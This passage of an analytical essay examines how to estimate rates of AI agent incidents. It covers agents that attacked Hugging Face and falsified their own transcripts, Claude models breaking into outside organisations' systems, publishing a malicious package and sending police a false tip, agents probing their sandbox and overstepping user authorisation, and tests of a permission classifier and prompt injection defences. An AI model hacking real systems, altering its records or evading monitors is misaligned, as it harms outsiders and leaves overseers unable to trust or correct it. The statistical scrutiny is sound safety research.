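The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

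Those figures give very different rates depending on the denominator. The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 7% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these evaluations. The first figure describes what agents did once they had found the group, and the second is closer to the risk that one more agent started in the same conditions would attack. Neither figure depends on the agents being independent, which they were not, since they recruited one another.

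Wijk and colleagues could test recall because they had both the board and the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because most had small gaps. If that means 91 of the 100 messages, the exact confidence interval is 84% to 96%.

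This is a much stronger check than OpenAI's match with employee reports, because the investigators knew the size of the sample, chose it at random and did not depend on anyone noticing something odd. The method still cannot count agents that left no message on that board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the same internal service. The investigators thought this was plausible but did not examine it closely, and they also found some communication elsewhere.

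Another weakness was that the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

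OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Because a developer can refuse future investigations, it has some influence over the current one, even if it never tries to use that influence.

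### When agents can alter the record

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, in small tests that were easy to spot. The automated search behind this figure missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. More careful falsification would also have been harder to find, but the investigators think they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had done it on a large scale.

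If an agent interferes with what the system records, the log entry is false from the start, so proof that nobody altered the log afterwards does not help.

Falsified records also make the usual corrections for missing data unreliable. Suppose an operator has 1,000 apparently clean runs and learns that 70 of the records are unreliable. Dropping them would raise the upper bound on the rate of safety events only from 0.30% to 0.32%. But an agent has the most reason to alter its record when it has done something forbidden. If all 70 records hid a safety event, the true rate would be 7%. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* treats concealment as missing data that lowers the estimated rate of violations.

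An operator can limit the damage from falsified logs by keeping a second record on a system the agent cannot reach and comparing the two. The best second record may be one that another organization keeps. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts pointed to the same date. This agreement is good evidence for the date, because the agents would have had to falsify both companies' records in the same way to produce it.

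## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching old evaluation transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. By September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident.

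Most of the 481 million transcripts came from runs in which no such incident could have happened, so dividing four by 481 million would not measure the risk.

### Three searches

All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But the test environment, which came from an outside partner called Irregular, was misconfigured and had a live internet connection.

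| Model | What it did | Runs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, and took user data | 4 | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 | July |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, searched nearby addresses and broke into a company's system | 1 | July |
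| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost its target and took control of an outsider's machine | 1 | August |

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Staff relied on an AI agent to save time, and it missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, which had also investigated the incident at OpenAI. The set contained the fourth incident, from January.

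Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including those from non-hacking evaluations, reinforcement learning and helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gets the order wrong, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started the largest scan.

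### Choosing the exposure

The table compares four possible denominators.

| Denominator | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.2 million transcripts sent to Claude for review | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 141,006 runs in the July search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Runs in the partner's environments with an open connection | 7 | Unknown |

The first figure is misleading because about 98% of the transcripts had none of the signs of internet access that the first scan looked for. Many came from tasks where the model was not asked to attack anything. Helper agents also have their own logs, so one run can produce several transcripts, which enlarges the denominator without adding risk.

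The second denominator is too broad because an agent's transcript can contain a web address even if the agent has no internet connection. The third seems much closer to the right measure of exposure, but it includes runs that may not have had a connection. It also leaves out the set found in August.

The right denominator for the rate is the number of hacking exercises that ran with an open connection and without safeguards. Neither the July report nor the September one gives this number, though Anthropic could settle the question by publishing it. If there were 1,000 such runs, the rate would be 0.7%, and if there were 10,000, it would be 0.07%.

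In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had lost its assigned target or failed to get the flag from it. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the early Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it an address that another machine was using. If stalled exercises carry most of the risk, the best denominator is an even narrower one, the number of stalled runs with an open connection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they run it, for much the same reason.

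A separate test shows how high the rate can be when every run has the opportunity for an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (exact 95% interval 10% to 36%). The test covered only one model on one challenge, and the institute's definition of an event may be broader than the one behind Anthropic's four incidents. But the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain the gap between 21% and one in 69 million.

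### Seven runs, four incidents, one partner

Four of the seven runs were of the same exercise, in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, so the seven are not independent observations. The partner had chosen a fictional name that matched a real one and left the connection open, so any run that searched for the name could make the same mistake.

The four runs may have influenced one another. During the attack, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Such accounts could make a model more likely to treat the site as part of the exercise.

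The incidents also share causes. All four happened in one partner's environments, under instructions that wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route.

What counts as one event depends on the question, and the choice greatly affects the uncertainty. The third column below shows the average number of events Anthropic might expect if it repeated the testing under the same conditions.

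| Unit counted | Count | Exact 95% interval for the expected count | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 5 |
| Incident | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| Partner with an open connection | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

Counting runs gives the narrowest interval only because it treats four repeats of one mistake as separate evidence. The effective sample size is closer to four, or even one. Incidents are the better unit for counting the organisations harmed, because all four Opus 4.7 runs harmed the same company.

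The number of partners matters most for predicting the next incident. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been sealed, so the risk depends largely on how often someone leaves a connection open. The search provides one case of this. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had used ten separately built environments and one was faulty. The 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty environments would run from 0.3% to 45%, and millions more transcripts from the same ten environments would not narrow it.

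### How much the wide scan could have missed

The four known incidents provide a rough test of the wide scan's recall. The scan found all four again, which puts the lower 95% limit on its recall at 47%. At that recall, it would have missed all of five further incidents only about 4% of the time. On these figures, Anthropic is unlikely to have overlooked many equally serious cases.

This reasoning assumes that the scan misses incidents independently. The July search gives reason to doubt that, because a single gap caused it to miss a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff also knew about the four incidents when they designed the wide scan, so they may have built it to find cases like those. A fairer test would be to plant copies of the incident transcripts, altered to have different targets and methods, among the 481 million.

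One of Anthropic's offline monitors, which review transcripts after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The wide scan found that incident, but it also used a model to read transcripts, so similar reasoning might have caused it to miss other incidents.

Outsiders did little to alert Anthropic to these incidents. When Anthropic notified the three organisations from the July search, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's own security system removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search. OpenAI checked its count against reports from employees, but an operator in this position can't do the same with outside reports because hardly any outsiders report incidents.

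The searches also came late, and the January incident went undiscovered for at least six months. Anthropic explained in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations ended, although it runs hacking evaluations many thousands of times.

### Reading the same logs again

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the transcripts between July and September. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in how the model behaves. The models had been working under false instructions and repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On 31 August the company added two faults in the models' behaviour to its explanation. In September it called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted making strong claims about Claude's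 beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new reading is based on experiments with the old transcripts. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while pursuing the flag in the original run, where it clearly drew that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

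Staff also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then let the model continue. When the edits strengthened the evidence of a real connection, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of runs.

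This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If a false belief had been the only cause, weakening it should have made the model more cautious. The experiments are limited because AI graders classified most of the outputs and the wording of a follow-up question could change the model's answer. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions, such as this one, more than any single rate.

Later tests also weakened a second conclusion in the July report. The report had expressed cautious optimism because the internal research model, then Anthropic's newest, stopped its attack after recognising that its target was a real company. When staff reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. One success in one run has an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%, so the July result was compatible with a rate that low.

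The model might still have stopped later, but Anthropic does not know how strongly the model's decisions were correlated. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it could have carried on indefinitely.

The account of the actions in the logs barely changed between the two readings, although Anthropic corrected a few details, such as how long the package stayed online. The explanation changed a great deal, and the later version is somewhat more believable because it is less flattering to the company. METR has an agreement to examine all four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

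### Rerunning a rare event

Real incidents are too rare to use for comparing models. Anthropic saw 123 incidents in 150 runs of a simulation. At the rate found in the July search, six runs in 141,006, it would need about 2.9 million runs to see that many.

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios. In the first, the model can solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the task's stated limits. A run counts if the model does something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. The second gives the model ordinary coding work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

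| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag (150 runs each) | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
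| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

If the 150 runs are independent, the interval for Mythos 5 in the first scenario is 75% to 88%, and the intervals for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are roughly 24% to 39% and 25% to 41%. Mythos 5 is clearly worse than the two newer models in this scenario, and those two show no sign of a difference. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in the sandbox scenario.

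The zeros in the last column are some evidence that those models rarely attack, because the scenario can produce attacks. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure, from about 26% to 52%, is what 50 runs would give. If the other models also had 50 runs each, the upper bound on their attack rate would be about 6%.

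These rates apply only once the conditions for trouble are in place. The chance of an incident in actual use is

P(incident) = P(conditions arise) × P(harm, given the conditions)

and the simulation estimates only the second factor. With Mythos 5's 82%, conditions that arise in one run in a thousand would produce about eight incidents in 10,000 runs, and conditions that arise in one in a million would produce fewer than one in a million runs. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions arise, so the replications cannot supply the missing exposure.

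The second factor may be wrong too. An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which Anthropic expects raised the rates. In every run with severe harm, the model also considered the situation fake in some way, which it was. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet. A model that behaves badly only when it detects a simulation would look worse in these tests than in use. But the models in the original incidents called the real internet a simulation, so a model that misbehaves when it thinks a scenario is fake may also misbehave on the real internet.

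The real incidents are a rough check on the simulated ranking, and they offer little support for it. Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven real runs, yet its simulated rate of 22% is among the lowest. The most likely reason is that Opus 4.7 happened to run the exercise with the unlucky company name, which a test of general tendencies would not predict.

Resuming a real transcript just before the harmful step is a compromise between the two kinds of evidence. The model sees the history of the incident, and staff can sample its next step as often as they like. But if another model wrote that history, the model being tested has to continue from actions it might never have taken. The results also depend heavily on the transcript. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time on the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time on the Opus 4.7 transcript and almost never on the research model's.

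An average over those three transcripts would be weak evidence of how Opus 5 behaves in a fourth situation, and taking more samples from each would not help much. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning is also clustered, with twelve scenarios run five times each. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, those 60 runs would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

### The October report and the false police tip

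The September result covered only cases as severe as the four incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents.

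The report is a collection of examples, so it cannot show how often such incidents occur. The best-known example came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

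Whether the tip counts as a safety event depends on the rule for counting. The instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. An operator who counted only broken instructions might leave the tip out, while one who counted false statements to real people would include it. Most random webpages have no form that reaches the police, so using all the pages visited as the exposure would repeat the mistake of dividing by 481 million transcripts.

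| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the discovery date, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the notification date. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not noticed the tip because it had been marked as spam, so this incident, too, could be discovered only through the developer's logs.

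The model sent the tip seven weeks before Anthropic published the results of its wide scan, but Anthropic didn't find it until 19 days after publication. The scan may not have covered the transcript, or the reviewing model may have missed it or rated it as minor. A reader who concluded from the September results that nothing else had gone wrong would have been mistaken.

Clusters probably affect these milder cases too. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. One recurring fault in the test set-up could have caused all 20, so they may not be independent events.

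Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the danger, but if no such incidents occur while access is off, that will not be evidence that the models have become more careful on the open internet.

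## A permission classifier tested on 52 real mistakes

Developers can also use records of misbehaving agents to test the mechanisms meant to stop them. Anthropic did this for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most file changes and commands. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run without the user's approval.

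In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

Claude Code runs many low-risk actions, such as reading files, without consulting the classifier. The classifier judges the riskier ones in up to two passes. The first is quick and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

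| Test set | Cases | Error | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarm | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |

The intervals are based on assumed counts of 40, 9 and 57 errors. The two miss rates differ by more than chance would explain, and the synthetic cases were again easier than the real ones. The real cases were also more varied than the synthetic ones, which were all data leaks. The interval for the synthetic set may be too narrow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and so resemble one another.

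The slower pass makes the classifier less disruptive but also less safe. The quick pass alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the slower pass cut that to about 40. It also raised the miss rate on the overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, or about five more misses out of 52. A single run over the 52 cases could not produce a 6.6% miss rate, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic probably averaged several runs, which reduces the effect of the classifier's randomness but adds no new cases.

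### How the 52 cases were chosen

Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee denied the action or a later review flagged it. The set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. The set excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and no review flagged. These may be common, since users approve 93% of permission prompts.

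A test set of mistakes that people noticed can make the classifier look better than it is if people mostly notice blatant mistakes, as OpenAI's employees may have done. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of overeager actions are blatant and half subtle, and that the classifier misses 10% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Its true miss rate is 30%. If people notice 80% of the blatant actions but only 10% of the subtle ones, eight ninths of the actions in the test set will be blatant, and the measured miss rate will be about 14%.

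The sample could also be biased the other way, toward actions that are harder to catch than average, because an action that a review flagged afterwards may already have got past an employee. Anthropic does not say how many of the 52 cases came from each route.

Anthropic's engineers also tuned the classifier's quick pass on these cases and compared scores on them when deciding what the classifier should read. The 17% miss rate may therefore be lower than the rate on new cases of the same kind.

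A later test avoided this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped with new attacks. It can't replace the 17% figure, because the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

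Later summaries can easily omit the sample size. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that auto mode catches "roughly 83% of overeager behaviors" but doesn't mention the 52 cases or give a confidence interval, which would run from 70% to 92%.

### What the false-alarm rate assumes

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is correct only if every blocked action in the ordinary traffic was harmless, and Anthropic does not describe anyone checking this. If ten of the 10,000 actions were overeager and the classifier stopped eight of them, only 32 of the 40 blocks were false alarms. The false-alarm rate would fall only slightly, to 0.32%, but a fifth of the blocks would have been correct.

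It is also unclear whether the 10,000 actions include those that Claude Code allows without running the classifier. If only a quarter of them reached the classifier, it wrongly blocked 1.6% of the actions it checked.

Counts of blocked actions include false alarms. In August, Anthropic noted that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and called this evidence that the classifier was useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, and the GitHub sessions in the first section averaged 46 tool calls. False alarms alone could therefore explain the Gusto figure.

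### Why the miss rate depends on the tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate of 81% on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to a different workload and do not think the two results contradict each other.

The same classifier can have both miss rates. Suppose it misses 10% of overeager actions when the user's limits are clear and 85% when they are ambiguous. These figures are invented, but any large difference between the two kinds of case would have a similar effect.

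| Share of ambiguous cases | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 95% | 81% |

Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed among high-risk patients typically detects a smaller share of cases when used on people at lower risk. A test's miss rate therefore depends on the cases used to measure it.

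A November retest shows how much unclear limits matter. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on the same set of ambiguous tasks. Claude Code proposed 24 actions outside the permitted limits, and its classifier approved 13 of them, or 54% (exact interval 33% to 74%). The classifier blocked the other 11 (46%) and 19 of the 52 permitted actions (37%), which is not significant evidence that it distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones.

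Across three companies' coding agents, Yang and colleagues found that 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that were missing from both the request and the information the agent had gathered. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

They then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's classifier now missed 2 of the 24, compared with 16 when they resubmitted the original requests, and its false alarms fell from 42% to 2%. These results are close to a best case, because the added rules came from the answer key. The classifier's judgments also varied between runs, with 13, 10 and 16 misses in three runs on the same 24 actions with the original requests.

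Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the classifier was wrong to approve an action that broke an unstated rule. But a human reviewer who saw only the request would not have known the unstated rules either.

Vague requests also make agents overstep more often. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out and in none when the prompt included it. A company whose staff write vague requests could therefore face more overeager actions and catch a smaller share of them.

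### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Its main evidence for the change was a comparison with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

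| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands (exact interval 11.6% to 15.8%), and auto mode caught 89%. The split of 800 to 6 cannot be due to chance. Auto mode would let through more commands like these than manual review only if its users encountered nearly eight times as many.

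Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse those commands as the rest.

The classifier's 89% is less certain than it would seem from the number of testers, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used. If nine commands were spread evenly over the testers, and the classifier always blocked eight and always allowed the ninth, it would score 89%. But the exact confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from 52% to almost 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's misses in March mostly involved actions the user seemed to have approved. The study therefore does not justify replacing the 17% miss rate with 11%.

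A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by blocking everything, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the study. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes this explanation unlikely, but it came from different traffic and an earlier version of the classifier.

The human catch rate also depends on the setting. The testers were working on other people's code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players missed about a third of the threats, a much smaller share than the testers missed, but they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that tried to access things such as stored passwords.

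Threats are rare in real work, so the testers' inattention is probably closer to ordinary use. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write still often approve at least one type of action without looking closely.

In the study, testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but part of the decline could reflect who was still being tested, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would separate the two effects, but Anthropic does not say whether the study did so.

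The study compares auto mode with typical users, who may be the right baseline for choosing a default. But Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the session logs add

Anthropic also compared manual and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

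These sessions involved real work and real harm, which the study could not include. But the rates apply only to flagged sessions, and the comparison could reverse across all sessions if the safety systems flag auto mode more often. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, with 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode. Readers also need those counts to calculate uncertainty intervals for the two percentages.

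Users also choose their mode, and that choice is related to risk. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in the product documentation, recommends manual mode for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake does serious damage, even if both modes catch the same share of mistakes.

Some commands in manual mode also ran without human review. By June, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Comparing auto mode with manual mode in the logs therefore means comparing it with a mixture of human review and no review.

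The controlled study is much better evidence that the classifier itself causes the difference. Every tester saw a dangerous command, so the number of such commands is known, and auto mode was tested on the same ones. The study cannot show whether auto mode reduces harm overall, because people may give an agent longer or riskier tasks once it stops asking for permission. Anthropic could have measured this by switching a random half of accounts to the new default first, then comparing serious harm across all sessions in both halves.

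### 720 attempts on 72 scenarios

The classifier also has to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or file that the agent reads. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The higher figure is safer for a user who will face attacks outside the test.

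Readers can't use the zeros to estimate how closely attempts at the same scenario agree, but in the same test, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If the results for each scenario were published, readers could estimate the correlation and use it for the Claude models. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods and found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as their stated level implied.

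The test is also weak evidence that auto mode itself stopped the attacks. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 with auto mode on. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred with it off. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, which left almost none for the classifier to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and might have worked better if they had been optimised against the models under test.

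The software developer Simon Willison accepted the comparison with human reviewers but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed to a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack outside the test set that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. Even the 4% bound allows for this. It limits the share of similar scenarios that would succeed, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep looking for it.

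## Waymo's injury record over 270 million miles

Waymo can compare its record with an outside standard, because police records show how often people crash in the same cities. Its cars have also driven enough miles for it to measure their injury rate closely. Waymo reports on its safety data page that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo also reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

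| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which suit events per mile, and are calculated as if the human rate were known. A crash counts regardless of who was at fault, and the injured person can be anyone involved, including a pedestrian or someone in another car.

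The result has been stable as Waymo's mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across driverless-car companies, reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. Their newest peer-reviewed study, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The current data have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with 404 expected. The reduction in rear-end collisions was much smaller, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

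### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

With this many miles, the main uncertainty is in the human crash rate. Waymo estimates this rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because its own rate is also per vehicle. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

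Waymo then makes two corrections to the injury benchmark. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the police count to include them. It makes no such correction for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its record look slightly worse by comparison.

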